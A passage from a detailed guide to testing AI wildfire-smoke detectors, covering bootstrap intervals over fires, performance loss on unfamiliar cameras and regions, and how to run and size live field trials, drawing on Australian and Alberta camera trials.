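| 0 | 4,900 | ± 1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 557 | ± 3.1 points |
| 0.3 | 201 | ± 5.1 points |
| 0.5 | 123 | ± 6.6 points |
| 1 | 62 | ± 9.2 points |

The true value of ρ for SmokeyNet isn't known, but it must be well above 0, because the model missed every smoke frame of one fire and made many of its false positives in three cloudy sequences.

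Even 62 may be too high a count of separate fires. Two of those cloudy sequences come from different cameras but have the same date and fire name, the Border Fire of 6 August 2020. The 28 sequences in *AI4Fire* showed only 17 fires. At the same ratio, SmokeyNet's test set would contain about 38 fires.

Nobody has to guess ρ if the results for each fire are available. A method called the bootstrap estimates the uncertainty directly:

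1. List the fires, with the number of correct and wrong frames for each. Combine all cameras that saw the same fire.
2. Draw as many fires as the list contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate the score from all the frames of the drawn fires.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

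Drawing single frames instead would give an interval that is far too narrow, because it ignores how much one whole fire can shift recall. The fire that SmokeyNet missed completely has roughly 41 smoke frames, under 2% of the total, but leaving them out raises recall from 76.5% to about 77.7%, and counting them twice lowers it to about 75.2%.

*AI4Fire* drew whole fires 20,000 times. Because 17 fires are few, the researchers widened the smoke intervals by 11.5%, using the factor

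t × √(G / (G − 1)) / 1.96

where G is the number of fires and t is the value from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, here 2.12. They describe this as a rough check without a guaranteed level of confidence. With 62 fires, the same factor would add only 3%. The method makes a visible difference to their conclusions. With the reference frame, Claude Opus 5 found four more smoke frames and lost none, a gain of 3.6 points, but the interval runs from −0.4 to 7.3, so the gain may be chance.

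To compare two models, a tester should repeatedly draw a sample of fires, score both models on the same sample, and calculate the difference. This removes much of the uncertainty caused by some fires being harder than others. Wang and colleagues' model is 1.2 points more accurate than SmokeyNet on FIgLib, and only a paired comparison like this could show whether it would still lead on a different selection of fires.

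The bootstrap can't help when a test has only one burn. *Obscured Wildfire Flame Detection by Spatio-temporal Analysis of Smoke Patterns* (2026) uses 839 clips from seven pairs of drone videos, all from one prescribed-fire area in Arizona. No way of dividing these clips can show how the model would do at a second site. Training data can have the same weakness. Ide and Yang note that one earlier smoke detector learned from many frames of just 12 scenes, so its effective sample may have been as small as 12.

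The bootstrap also fails when a model makes no errors, because every resample then gives 100%. Even then, the number of fires in the test set limits how precisely the miss rate can be estimated. Dewangan and colleagues criticise two early test sets, the smaller of which has 10 videos, five of them showing smoke. A detector that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of fires (at 95% confidence), even with hundreds of frames per video.

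## Testing on cameras and conditions the model has not seen

A careful split and a bootstrap show how a model would do on more fires from the same cameras, places and seasons, but a buyer usually has different cameras in a different place. Researchers estimate how much performance drops after such a change by training a model on one image set and testing it on another, and the drop is often large. Lostanlen and colleagues trained a detector on the Nemo image set, and its F1 was 0.87 on Nemo's test images and 0.24 on Fuego's.

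### How images at a new site differ

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the images a model learned from and those it meets in use.

| What differs | What changes |
|---|---|
| Camera and compression | Sharpness, colour and zoom; heavy compression smooths away faint texture, and infrared night mode removes colour |
| Landscape | The background, and the local things that resemble smoke, such as dust roads and steam vents |
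| Weather and season | Fog, haze, snow and dry grass; also how often fires occur |
| Hour | Low sun, glare and darkness; also how often fires occur |
| Distance and plume size | How much of the image the smoke fills, and how faint it is |
| Type of fire | The colour and thickness of the smoke, and whether flames are visible |

The base-rate correction described earlier adjusts only for differences in how often fires occur by season and hour. It can't correct for the other differences in the table, because they change how the images look. If a model scores fog higher than a faint smoke plume, it will still do so after the correction.

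Arithmetic can help in one more case. If only the mix of conditions changes, and a tester has measured each condition separately, then

recall at the new site = sum of (share of fires in each condition × recall in that condition)

Suppose a detector finds 95% of large plumes, 80% of medium ones and 40% of small ones. On a test set with 60% large, 30% medium and 10% small plumes, its recall is 85%. On a hilltop where the shares of large and small plumes are reversed, its recall is 57.5%. This formula can't be used to estimate recall in a condition that nobody tested.

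### Six wildfire image sets tested against one another

Lostanlen and colleagues trained the same small detector, YOLOv8, separately on six image sets. They chose each detector's threshold on validation images from its own set, then ran it on the test images from all six. The table gives the F1 scores and, for each training set, the average share of the image that a box around smoke covers.

| Trained on | AiForMankind | Fuego | PyroNear | Nemo | SmokeFrames-2.4k | SmokeFrames-50k |
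|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiForMankind (1.3%) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Fuego (0.2%) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| PyroNear (1.0%) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Nemo (7.3%) | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SmokeFrames-2.4k (14.2%) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| SmokeFrames-50k (14.4%) | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

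The sets fall into two groups, three with small plumes and three with large ones. Detectors average an F1 of 0.74 on test images from the set they were trained on, though leakage within Nemo and SmokeFrames probably raises this figure. They average 0.68 on a different set from the same group and 0.36 on a set from the other group, so most of the loss comes with the change of group. Plume size is the obvious explanation, and Lostanlen and colleagues point to it, but the cameras change too. Nemo and both SmokeFrames sets come from the ALERTWildfire network, while Fuego comes from HPWREN.

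Some of the worst scores may be partly due to an unsuitable threshold. The SmokeFrames-2.4k detector, whose score falls from 0.83 to 0.10 on Fuego, had 100% precision there but only 5% recall, so its threshold may be too high for small plumes. The best thresholds for the six sets ranged from 0.04 to 0.19, so a threshold carried over from one set can easily be wrong for another. An operator can reset the threshold at a new site using only fire-free footage, by lowering it until false alarms reach the agreed limit, but this doesn't show how many fires the detector will miss.

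Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AusSmoke meets MultiNatSmoke*, separated plume sizes within one test set. Their models mark the individual pixels that show smoke, so the F1 scores count pixels. A plume is small if it fills less than 0.5% of the image and large if it fills more than 2.5%. A model trained on Smoke5K, where 77% of the plumes are large, scored 0.74 on large plumes and 0.29 on small ones. The same type of model trained on about 60,000 images from several countries, over half of them with small plumes, scored 0.88 and 0.76. Small plumes are harder for both models, but the difference shrinks from 45 points to 13. (Smoke5K is also much smaller and consists mostly of synthetic images, so plume size can't take all the blame.)

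### Why a high score on one set is a poor guide to the next

Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Fire and Smoke Datasets in 20 Years*, ran a larger comparison of the same kind. They trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on each of 11 image sets and tested each trained model on all 11. Averaged over their table, accuracy was 96.7% on the set a model was trained on and 56.2% on the other ten. A model trained on a Kaggle set of web pictures was 99.56% accurate on that set and 5.50% on one called FiSmo. The model trained on D-Fire was 98.03% accurate on D-Fire, 90.10% on FiSmo and 11.38% on a set called FIRE.

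An accuracy of 5.50% on a yes-or-no question, where reversing every answer would give 94.5%, probably reflects the make-up of the test images. In many of the FiSmo results, precision is 100% and accuracy equals recall, which happens when every test image shows fire. The Kaggle model's recall on FiSmo was 6%, so it mostly missed fires. Individual results should be treated with caution, because one cell lists a recall of 40% with an F1 of 100%, which is impossible. Several of the sets also consist of drone images, which show a view that a hilltop camera will never produce.

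The averages are still a reason to be cautious about choosing a system by its published score. The model trained on FIRE, a set of only 999 images, had the lowest accuracy on its own test images (92.3%) but the highest average accuracy on the other sets (77.4%). The Kaggle model had the highest accuracy on its own test images but averaged 54.7% on the other sets.

High accuracy on a second image set can also mislead if the two sets share images. The model trained on Kaggle was 97.9% accurate on FF-Det, and the model trained on FF-Det was 98.5% accurate on Kaggle. Each set contains 1,900 images from the web, half with fire and half without, so many of the images may well be in both.

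Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took more care to avoid overlap between training and test data in *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*. They trained eight networks on their own collection, GWFP, and tested them on FlameVision, a separate set of 8,600 images. They rejected two other candidate test sets because both contain footage from HPWREN cameras, which also supplied part of GWFP.

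| Network | Accuracy on GWFP | Accuracy on FlameVision |
|---|---|---|
| HTE-ResNet50 (their modified version of ResNet50) | 95.2% | 91.9% |
| ResNet18 | 95.0% | 82.3% |
| ResNet50 | 94.7% | 89.7% |
| Swin Transformer | 94.6% | 82.1% |
| HTE-ResNet50, video version | 93.3% | 90.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.5% | 87.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| HTE-ResNet18 | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The networks' scores differ by at most three points on GWFP but by as much as ten on FlameVision, and the networks rank quite differently on the two datasets. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A buyer who chose ResNet18 over MobileNetV2 for its 2.6-point lead on GWFP would get a network that scores 8.5 points lower on FlameVision.

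Hamdan and colleagues report a steeper fall in F1, from 94.5% to 61.2% for the Swin Transformer and from 95.1% to 86.4% for HTE-ResNet50. The accuracies are safer to rely on, because the Swin Transformer could have an F1 of 61.2% and an accuracy of 82.1% only if at most a third of the test images showed fire. Hamdan and colleagues say that 58% of the images in FlameVision do.

### EARL, a detector that learns each camera's ordinary view

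None of these experiments measured delay or counted alarms. Muksimova and Umirzakova did both on two image sets that their detector, EARL, had not seen in training. EARL also makes an interesting test because it tries to learn what is normal for each camera, which ought to help when the view changes. It works in four steps:

1. It divides each frame into 16 tiles. A neural network learns from fire-free footage to predict a numerical summary of each tile from the preceding frames, the camera's identity and the time of day.
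2. In use, EARL compares the prediction with the actual tile. It scales the difference by how much that tile usually varies on that camera at that hour, so a busy treeline has to change more than open sky before it counts as unusual.
3. It looks for four signs of young smoke: a large departure from the prediction, haze that thickens steadily, movement in a consistent direction, and persistence. It multiplies the four scores, so one weak sign pulls down the whole product. Drifting clouds brighten and darken, which fails the test of steady thickening. Leaves sway back and forth, and a bird is gone too soon.
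4. A second network combines the tiles and frames into one probability of smoke. EARL raises an alarm when a smoothed version of this stays above 0.5 for three frames in a row.

Training also penalises late alarms and false alarms directly, whereas most detectors learn only to label frames correctly. The printed formula for lateness can't be quite right, because it adds up the alarm signal at every moment after smoke appears, with more weight on later moments. An early alarm that stays on would therefore be penalised more than a late one, and never raising an alarm would not be penalised at all. The signal is presumably meant to be the probability that the first alarm comes at that moment. The penalty evidently helped, because without it the average delay rose from 1.52 to 2.2 minutes, while F1 fell by less than a point. Without the learning from fire-free footage, false alarms more than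 doubled.

Muksimova and Umirzakova trained EARL and several rivals on FIgLib, making sure that no fire and, where possible, no camera appeared in both the training and test sets. They then ran the detectors unchanged on PyroNear-2025, a newer version of Lostanlen and colleagues' collection with 640 fires in four countries, and on SKLFS-WildFire.

| Test set | Detector | Average delay (minutes) | Recall | False alarms per camera-day |
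|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIgLib | EARL | 1.52 | 83.7% | 0.21 |
| PyroNear-2025 | EARL | 3.61 | 69.7% | 0.73 |
| PyroNear-2025 | EARL, recalibrated | 3.20 | 72.8% | 0.58 |
| PyroNear-2025 | SmokeyNet | 5.80 | 61.3% | 1.21 |
| SKLFS-WildFire | EARL | 4.08 | 66.8% | 0.82 |
| SKLFS-WildFire | EARL, recalibrated | 3.70 | 69.6% | 0.66 |
| SKLFS-WildFire | SmokeyNet | 6.40 | 57.4% | 1.47 |

EARL was faster than every rival on the unfamiliar sets, with higher recall and fewer false alarms, so it did not gain its speed by allowing more of them. But its delay grew to between 2.4 and 2.7 times the FIgLib figure, and its false alarms to between 3.5 and 3.9 times. SmokeyNet's delay and false-alarm rate, which were 3.1 minutes and 0.61 per camera-day on FIgLib, both roughly doubled. EARL raised about a third as many false alarms as SmokeyNet on FIgLib but more than half as many on the new sets, so a buyer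 who knew only the FIgLib results would have overestimated its advantage in false alarms.

The absolute figures are less trustworthy than the ranking. EARL's 0.21 false alarms per camera-day were measured on footage selected for difficulty, not on ordinary days. SKLFS-WildFire is poorly suited to measuring alarms or delay because Wang and colleagues built it from short clips, with about 15 sampled frames each. Their description gives no ignition times, so it is unclear from what point the 4.08 minutes are measured.

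### Surveillance cameras in buildings and streets

There is less evidence for ordinary security cameras. Taş (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection*, tested a complete system that checks a detector's output for motion, ignores zones an operator has marked as hot, and raises an alarm only if a detection persists. On 249 images from sources not used in training, the detector alone had a recall of 64% overall, 54% for flame and 75% for smoke.

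Taş then ran the whole system on an outside collection of video clips, at two settings.

| Setting | Clips with fire or smoke detected | False alarms in 79.6 seconds of fire-free video |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 of 18 (44%) | 0 |
| Sensitive | 11 of 18 (61%) | 2 |

The median alarm came within one to three seconds, not counting the clips the system missed. With 18 clips, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 22% to 69% at the cautious setting and 36% to 83% at the sensitive one.

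The fire-free video is far too short to estimate the false-alarm rate. Two false alarms in 79.6 seconds would be about 2,200 a day, and even zero could occur with a true rate of more than 3,000 a day. Taş also ran the system for 8.38 hours to record the load on the computer. Counting false alarms over those hours would have been much more informative.

The other large gap is testing at night. Many security cameras switch to infrared after dark, and their pictures turn nearly grey, so a detector can no longer use the orange of a flame. The system detects this mode, boosts the contrast and lowers its thresholds, but Taş had no labelled infrared footage to test it on, so its performance at night is unknown.

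Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fire Detection Across Indoor and Outdoor Scenes*, used 123,696 images to study a larger change of setting, between indoor and outdoor scenes. Their best model was 89.4% accurate when it learned from labelled indoor images and was tested on outdoor ones, but 79.1% accurate when it learned from labelled outdoor images and was tested on indoor ones. They suggest that lamps, screens and reflections make indoor scenes harder for a model that has seen only landscapes.

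Those figures overstate how well a system would perform if it were moved directly from one setting to the other, because the models also trained on unlabelled images from the new setting, using methods that push the network towards features common to both. For each method, Li, Gao and colleagues reported the score from the training stage that did best on the test images, which makes the result too optimistic. All five methods they compared use images from the new setting, so the comparison doesn't measure how much worse a model would perform without them.

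About 68% of the indoor images show fire. If the test images have the same mix, a program that always reports fire would be about 68% accurate indoors, only 11 percentage points below the best model.

### How much of the loss developers can recover

Training on more varied images and adjusting the system to each site are both good responses to these problems.

Lostanlen and colleagues trained one detector on the pooled training images from all six of their sets. It averaged an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the best detector trained on a single set, and on every set it did at least as well as the detector trained on that set alone. But because the pool included training images from all six sets, the result shows only that one model can serve several camera networks it was trained on. To learn how it performs on a new network, they would have to train on five sets and test on the sixth.

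Li, Zhao and colleagues tested two models on images from Australia, a country absent from the training data, and on a second set of drone images from Finland. They trained one model on SmokeSeg, which has about 6,100 images from the United States, and the other on 5,000 images from several countries. Neither model was trained on images from either test set. The more varied training raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.64 on the Australian images and from 0.84 to 0.88 on the Finnish ones, despite using slightly fewer images. The better model still marks Australian smoke rather badly, probably in part because 64% of the plumes in those images are small. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, since every image contains smoke.

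EARL's recalibration provides the best evidence for adjusting a system locally. The system needs only fire-free footage from the new camera to re-estimate how much each tile normally varies, so nobody has to label smoke or retrain the network. Recalibration recovered the following shares of the drop from FIgLib.

| | PyroNear-2025 | SKLFS-WildFire |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay | 20% | 15% |
| Lost recall | 22% | 17% |
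| Added false alarms | 29% | 26% |

This is worth having because it requires almost no resources and improves all three measures, but more than 70% of the loss remains. An operator would also have to choose the footage carefully. Statistics gathered in a clear August won't match conditions in November fog, and if the footage contains smoke from a smouldering fire, the system will learn to treat that smoke as normal.

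### A test for an unfamiliar site

A buyer can arrange a fairer test than most of those above with three decisions.

A test on unseen regions keeps all cameras in a region on the same side of the split, and the developer trains the model and sets its threshold without the held-out regions. Wang and colleagues' division by administrative region is a good pattern to follow. With five regions, the developer can run this test five times, leaving out a different region each time. The spread of the five results gives a rough idea of how the model might perform in a sixth region, which an average over mixed images can't provide.

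If the vendor will recalibrate the system on installation, the test should allow recalibration too, but with a fixed amount of footage, say two weeks, recorded before the test days. Also testing the system without recalibration shows how it will perform on a camera's first day.

The tester sorts fires and fire-free periods into a grid by weather, hour, plume size, camera type and kind of fire, and scores each group separately. Here is the weather part of such a grid, with invented results.

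| Weather | Fires | Detected within 10 minutes | Fire-free camera-days | False alarms per camera-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 45 | 42 (93%) | 350 | 0.04 |
| Haze or dust | 15 | 12 (80%) | 90 | 0.2 |
| Fog or low cloud | 10 | 5 (50%) | 60 | 1.0 |
| All | 70 | 59 (84%) | 500 | 0.18 |

On average, this system meets the limits suggested earlier by detecting at least 80% of fires within 10 minutes and raising no more than 0.2 false alarms per camera-day. In fog, it detects only half the fires within 10 minutes and raises one false alarm per camera-day, five times the limit. If fog covered a network of 600 cameras, staff with time to check 120 alerts a day would receive 600 false alarms.

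Hamdan and colleagues' results show why accuracy should be reported separately for each condition. HTE-ResNet50 was 95% accurate on ordinary colour images and 90% accurate on near-infrared ones. On a set devoted to fog, including drifting patches that resemble smoke, a version with an added motion check had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% but detected only 78% of the fires.

No test set can cover every combination of conditions. Four regions, three kinds of weather, three times of day and three plume sizes make 108 cells, and 70 fires would leave most of them empty. Reporting each condition separately is more practical, along with a few combinations where the model is likely to do badly, such as small plumes in haze. The fire-free half of the grid is easy to fill because every camera records days without fires. Planned burns can help fill the other half. Li, Zhao and colleagues placed cameras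 1 to 30 km from planned burns before they were lit, which let them choose the distance and record the first smoke. But crews usually avoid burning on hot, windy days, so images for those conditions will have to come from unplanned fires.

The test report should give the average detection rate, weighted by the conditions expected at the buyer's site, alongside the rates for the worst region and the worst condition, each with its number of fires. The number of fires matters because the worst of many small groups looks bad partly by chance. If a detector truly catches 90% of fires in each of 12 groups, and each group has 10 fires, there is a 58% chance that it will catch 70% or less in at least one group. A bad result in one group is therefore a reason to collect more fires of that kind before rejecting the system, and to find out in the meantime how often the buyer's cameras face those conditions.

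## Running a live trial before anyone relies on the system

In a shadow trial, the system runs live on the buyer's own cameras and a trial team records and checks its alerts, while the control room keeps finding fires in its usual way. The trial tests the system with the real data link, the camera's clock and the dirt on its lens, which isn't possible with saved footage, even from unfamiliar regions. Saved footage also includes only the fires and weather that somebody chose to keep.

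The trial should measure the share of fires that the system detects in time and the number of false alarms per camera-day. False alarms are easy to count because each one leaves a record. Missed fires leave no alert to check, so much of the work in a good trial is finding them.

### Setting up the trial

1. Give the vendor a fixed period to adjust the system to the site, then freeze everything that affects an alert, including the model version, the threshold, any masked areas and the rules for waiting and grouping. For a 2022 trial in Alberta, Canada, the vendors calibrated their systems before the test period began in July, according to FPInnovations' *The faster (the response) the better*. If a change can't wait, the count starts again from zero.

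2. Use the cameras, mountings and data links that the site will have in service, and log every outage. A fire that starts during an outage counts as missed, because the control room would have missed it too. A second figure can leave outages out, to show how well the software does when everything works.

3. Keep all the footage, including the hours without alerts. For each alert, record when the camera took the picture, when the software flagged it and when the alert reached a person. In the Australian trial described below, Matthews and colleagues had planned to time the reports by text message, but delivery delays varied so much that they had to drop the measurement. The Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) ran into other faults worth logging. PG&E's *Automated Fire Detection from Wildfire Alert Cameras* includes examples of detection boxes floating in the sky, far from the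 source of the smoke, and of images that came back without their time stamp.

4. Decide in advance what happens when the system finds a real fire that nobody has reported. The trial team has to pass it on at once, whatever that does to the data. It should also note that it did so, because crews may then put the fire out before anyone phones, which rules out a comparison with the first call.

5. Have two people judge each alert separately, without seeing the system's score. A reviewer who knows that the system was 97% sure will probably find smoke in a doubtful picture. Mixing in clips that triggered no alert helps too, since otherwise the reviewers know that the software flagged every clip. They need four possible answers: unplanned fire, planned burn or other harmless smoke, no smoke, and can't tell. The team can calculate the false-alarm rate twice, with the doubtful alerts counted as false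 and then as real, and report both.

6. Run the trial through the season with the most dangerous fires, and through the season with the most fog or dust if that is a different one.

Changing the software during a trial can make the results hard to interpret. In 2021, two utilities tested the commercial camera service Pano AI. According to EPRI's *360-Degree, AI-Based Imaging for Wildfire Situational and Locational Awareness* (2021), the false-positive rate fell from about 1.6% in late July to 0.37% in early October as the company improved its models. The utilities benefited, but the published detection times come from the November version of the software, so a reader can't tell both the speed and the false-positive rate of any single version.

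### Finding the fires that the system missed

To count the fires the system misses, the trial team needs a list of fires compiled without using the system. Any such list will leave out some fires.

| Source of the list | What it tends to leave out | Likely effect on the measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Remote fires, night fires and fires that die early | Too high, because fires that people notice are often large |
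| Lookout logs | Fires behind ridges, at night and outside the lookout season | Too high, because a camera on the same hill has the same blind spots |
| Satellite detections | Small or smouldering fires, and fires under cloud | Too high, because only larger or hotter fires remain |
| Review of footage without alerts | Faint plumes that the reviewers also overlook | Too high |
| Deliberately lit test fires | Fires in dangerous weather | Too high or too low, depending on the size of the test fires |

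Most of these errors inflate the measured detection rate, so it is best read as an upper limit. Combining several lists makes the rate more accurate, provided somebody removes the duplicates.

Lookouts are the most obvious comparison because they do the same job as the camera, but a trial that relied on them alone could easily leave out more fires than the camera missed. According to the Government of Alberta's *How we fight wildfires*, lookouts discover only about 30% of the province's fires each year, and they work for 30 to 180 days depending on the site and the season. They probably see a larger share than that, because their logs may also include fires that someone else reported first.

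Satellites cover remote country, but their pixels are coarse. In one example from *Wildfire Alert*, by the Wisconsin satellite research institute CIMSS, the pixel covers 12.2 square kilometres, or about 3.5 km on a side. That area can easily contain a prescribed burn as well as the fire in question. Staff at the US National Weather Service office in Duluth check the locations of camera alerts against satellite hotspots and known prescribed burns, according to WisBusiness' *Xcel Energy*. This is a sensible way to confirm alerts, but it can't find fires the cameras missed. To find those, the team has to start from the satellite hotspots and look for any without a camera alert.

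Time-lapse makes it feasible to review footage that triggered no alerts, even though fires are rare. At one frame a minute, twelve hours of daylight come to 720 frames, which play in 72 seconds at ten frames a second. Footage from thirty cameras over 90 days would take 54 hours to watch. A tired reviewer will miss faint smoke, so the team should insert clips of known fires and measure how many the reviewer finds.

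On a larger network, the team may have to review only a sample of the footage. It could watch all the footage in which the score came close to the threshold, for example, and a random 5% of the rest. Each missed fire found in the random part then counts as 20. Because finding just one raises the estimate from zero to 20, this part of the sample can reveal a system that misses a great many fires but can't measure a low miss rate.

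Comparing two incomplete lists of fires also gives an estimate of how many each one misses. Suppose a second system, or a lookout, reported 50 fires, and the system under test reported 40 of them. If the two find fires independently, the tested system's detection rate is about 40 / 50 = 80%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Real lists are rarely independent, because a big plume in clear air is easy for anyone to spot, so the estimate is usually too high.

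The team also has to decide which fires count as in view. A utility official in Arizona told Scientific American that smoke must rise high enough to be visible on camera, and that parts of the state have no cameras. A buyer needs the detection rate for all fires in the protected area and, separately, the rate for fires whose smoke appeared in the footage. If the first is low and the second is high, the remedy is more cameras. Whoever decides whether smoke was visible shouldn't know whether the system raised an alert, or they may label difficult misses "not visible".

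### Lighting test fires

Only test fires have an exactly known ignition time, and they can cover distances and terrain that the other fires in the trial miss. Their size is hard to choose, because every system would miss tiny fires at long range and detect huge ones. EPRI's *Smoke Detection Cameras* puts the typical distance for accurate detection of a 3-by-3-foot fire at about 300 yards. A fire 10 km away would have to be about 33 metres across to look equally wide, though a smaller one may be enough because smoke spreads well beyond the flames.

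The people watching must not know when or where a test fire will start. The Australian researchers found that this takes more care than it seems to.

### The Australian trial of 2010

After the Black Saturday bushfires of February 2009, the Australian government wanted to know how well commercial tower cameras detect fires. Matthews and colleagues tested three systems between 3 March and 15 May 2010. FireWatch and ForestWatch flagged smoke automatically, and company staff checked each alert before reporting it. The third, EYEfi, had no automatic smoke detection at the time, so its few reports provide little evidence about detection.

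In New South Wales, each company had a camera on the Mt Tumorrama fire tower near Tumut, alongside a trained human observer. In Victoria, the cameras stood on four towers in the Otway Ranges. The researchers allowed no significant changes to the software or hardware during the trial.

In a trial near Tumut, crews lit twelve test fires without first announcing them by radio, so the tower observer had no warning. The observer reported by telephone instead of radio so that the camera operators in the control room wouldn't overhear. Six of the fires started from a single point in forest. The others burned windrows, which are long heaps of logging debris, or patches of dead blackberries.

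| Test fires | Tower observer | FireWatch | ForestWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six in forest, 12–21 km away | 6 of 6, after 9–25 minutes | 1 of 6, after 44 minutes | 0 of 5 (poles obstructed the view of one) |
| Two blackberry patches, 17–18 km | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | View obstructed |
| Two windrows by day, about 8 km | 1 of 1 (off duty for the other) | 1 of 2, after 40 minutes | 1 of 2, after 20 minutes |
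| Two windrows at night, 5–6 km | Off duty; saw both the next morning | 2 of 2, one before ignition | 2 of 2, one before ignition |

All the delays are measured from ignition. For four of the forest fires, the researchers also noted when smoke first rose above the trees, and the observer reported those fires 3 to 11 minutes after that. FireWatch reported only one forest fire, and by then it was five times larger than when the observer had reported it.

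The headlights of the crews' vehicles probably triggered the two night alerts that came before ignition. Matthews and colleagues generously count both as detections. Under a stricter count, each system detected one of the two night fires. FireWatch detected that fire after 17 minutes and ForestWatch after 42, so the cameras were useful at an hour when the tower was empty.

FireWatch's software did much better than these results suggest. The company later searched the alerts that its operators had dismissed and found correct ones for five more of the test fires. The operators had reported four, so the software had raised an alert for nine of the twelve, including the headlights. Two of the nine were the blackberry patches that the observer missed. However, the company knew where and when each fire had started when it searched, and the trial report doesn't give the total number of dismissed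 alerts. If there were thousands, some would match a fire by chance.

The planned burns were easier to see, because crews lit large areas at once. FireWatch reported 12 of the 15 that the state agency lit in Victoria, but only five of them within half an hour. It took about a day to report some of the others, although in one case rain had put the burn out and crews had to relight it. ForestWatch reported all three burns that took place while its Victorian cameras had operators. The agency had published the places and planned dates of these burns on public websites, which the companies were free to check.

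The cameras plainly failed on the only wildfire, which burned 84 hectares at Yeodene. FireWatch reported it 43 minutes after the first emergency call, when crews had already arrived. ForestWatch had nobody watching its cameras in Victoria yet.

The largest sample came from farmers' private burns, mostly of crop stubble. While the Tumut tower was staffed, the observer and the cameras together recorded 47 of these burns. The observer reported 45, FireWatch five and ForestWatch two. The comparison puts the cameras at a disadvantage, because many burns were far beyond the roughly 15 km range for which their makers had designed them. Only four burns were within 20 km. The observer reported all four, while each automatic system reported only one, and it was the same burn.

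In Victoria, FireWatch reported 114 private burns from 6 April to 9 May and ForestWatch reported 85, but only 18 were on both lists. Matthews and colleagues conclude that both systems missed some. If the two systems had worked independently, FireWatch would have found about 21% of the burns (18 of ForestWatch's 85) and ForestWatch about 16% (18 of FireWatch's 114). However, ForestWatch reported only four burns after 22 April, and the estimates up to that date are 22% for FireWatch and 32% for ForestWatch. All these estimates are rough, because they also assume that the researchers recognised every burn that was on both lists, but they are hard to reconcile with a high detection rate.

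The conclusion that false alarms were not a problem is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers could match only 80 of FireWatch's 217 Victorian reports to a known burn or fire. Most of the other images probably showed smoke, since a person had looked at each one, but the researchers could have checked far more reports if they had run the trial in the permit season.

The season was the trial's main weakness. Bushfire CRC's *Bushfire detection camera trial* (2010) had announced a summer trial with the option of continuing into the autumn burning period, but the start slipped to March. Rain then left the fuel damp, so the test fires spread slowly, and even the largest covered less than half the average area that similar fires had reached after an hour in drier experiments in the 1980s. Summer fires grow faster and send up taller plumes, which should help a camera, but on the worst fire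 days wind also fills the air with dust. Matthews and colleagues photographed the same mountains from Canberra on two days in November 2009. Visibility was over 40 km on the day of low fire danger and 15 to 20 km on the day of extreme danger. They expected the cameras to do only slightly better in summer than they had in the trial.

They concluded that cameras could not replace staffed towers but could help at night and in remote places. The published version, *Field evaluation of two image-based wildland fire detection systems* (Matthews, Sullivan and colleagues, 2012), lists 31 planned agency fires instead of the 37 in the original report, perhaps because it counts some neighbouring burns as one.

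These systems date from 2010, so their results are a poor guide to how current detectors perform, but the researchers' test method is much less dated. They also found that equipment can get in the way when several systems are tested on one tower. Poles hid some fires from ForestWatch, and the FireWatch team attributed two late detections to glare from EYEfi's hardware.

### Six systems on one tower in Alberta

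A more recent trial compared detection systems at the Marten Mountain lookout tower near Slave Lake, Alberta, from 1 July to 15 September 2022. SA Forestry's *Local wildfire detection system shines* reported that FireHawk, which was developed in South Africa, won. FPInnovations, the Canadian research organisation that ran the trial with the province's wildfire and innovation agencies, confirms the year and the six systems: exci, Fireball, FireHawk, ForestWatch, IQ FireWatch and SmokeD.

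The trial recorded 54 events, including 14 wildfires and 33 test smokes. FireHawk did best of the six camera systems, detecting 88% of the test smokes at 10 to 20 km and 78% at 20 to 30 km. Its average reporting time was 3 to 10 minutes, depending on the distance, while the other five systems averaged more than 10 minutes. Twelve years after the Australian trial, the human lookout in a tower still did better than all six systems, with an average reporting time of 4 minutes over all distances and detections out to 46 km.

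SA Forestry's article relies heavily on the winner's own account and leaves out details a buyer would want, including how many of the 14 wildfires each system detected and how many test smokes there were at each distance. If there were eight at 10 to 20 km, a detection rate of 88% would mean seven were detected, and the true rate could be anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. FireHawk's average detection time was shorter at 30 to 40 km (7 minutes) than at 20 to 30 km (10 minutes). One likely reason is that it detected only the more obvious smokes at the longest range, and the average excludes those it missed.

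FireHawk raised 11 false alarms in 77 days, the fewest of the six systems, but the article gives no figures for the others. FireHawk's operators in Chile had already checked what the software flagged, so the software itself may have produced more false alarms. ForestWatch, IQ FireWatch and SmokeD also used operators, and these four systems did better than the two without. The operators may not be the reason, because the software differed too.

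### How many fires a trial needs

Suppose a system misses none of the n fires in a trial. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system detects all 17 fires in a season, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is 16%, so the trial can't rule out that it misses one fire in seven. The Australian observer detected six forest fires out of six, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, a trial needs 59 fires with no misses.

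A trial that allows no misses will often fail a good system, though. If a system truly misses 2% of fires, the chance that it detects all 59 is 0.98⁵⁹, or 30%. Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer, but the trial then needs more fires to prove the same thing.

| Misses allowed | Fires needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a system with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
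| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

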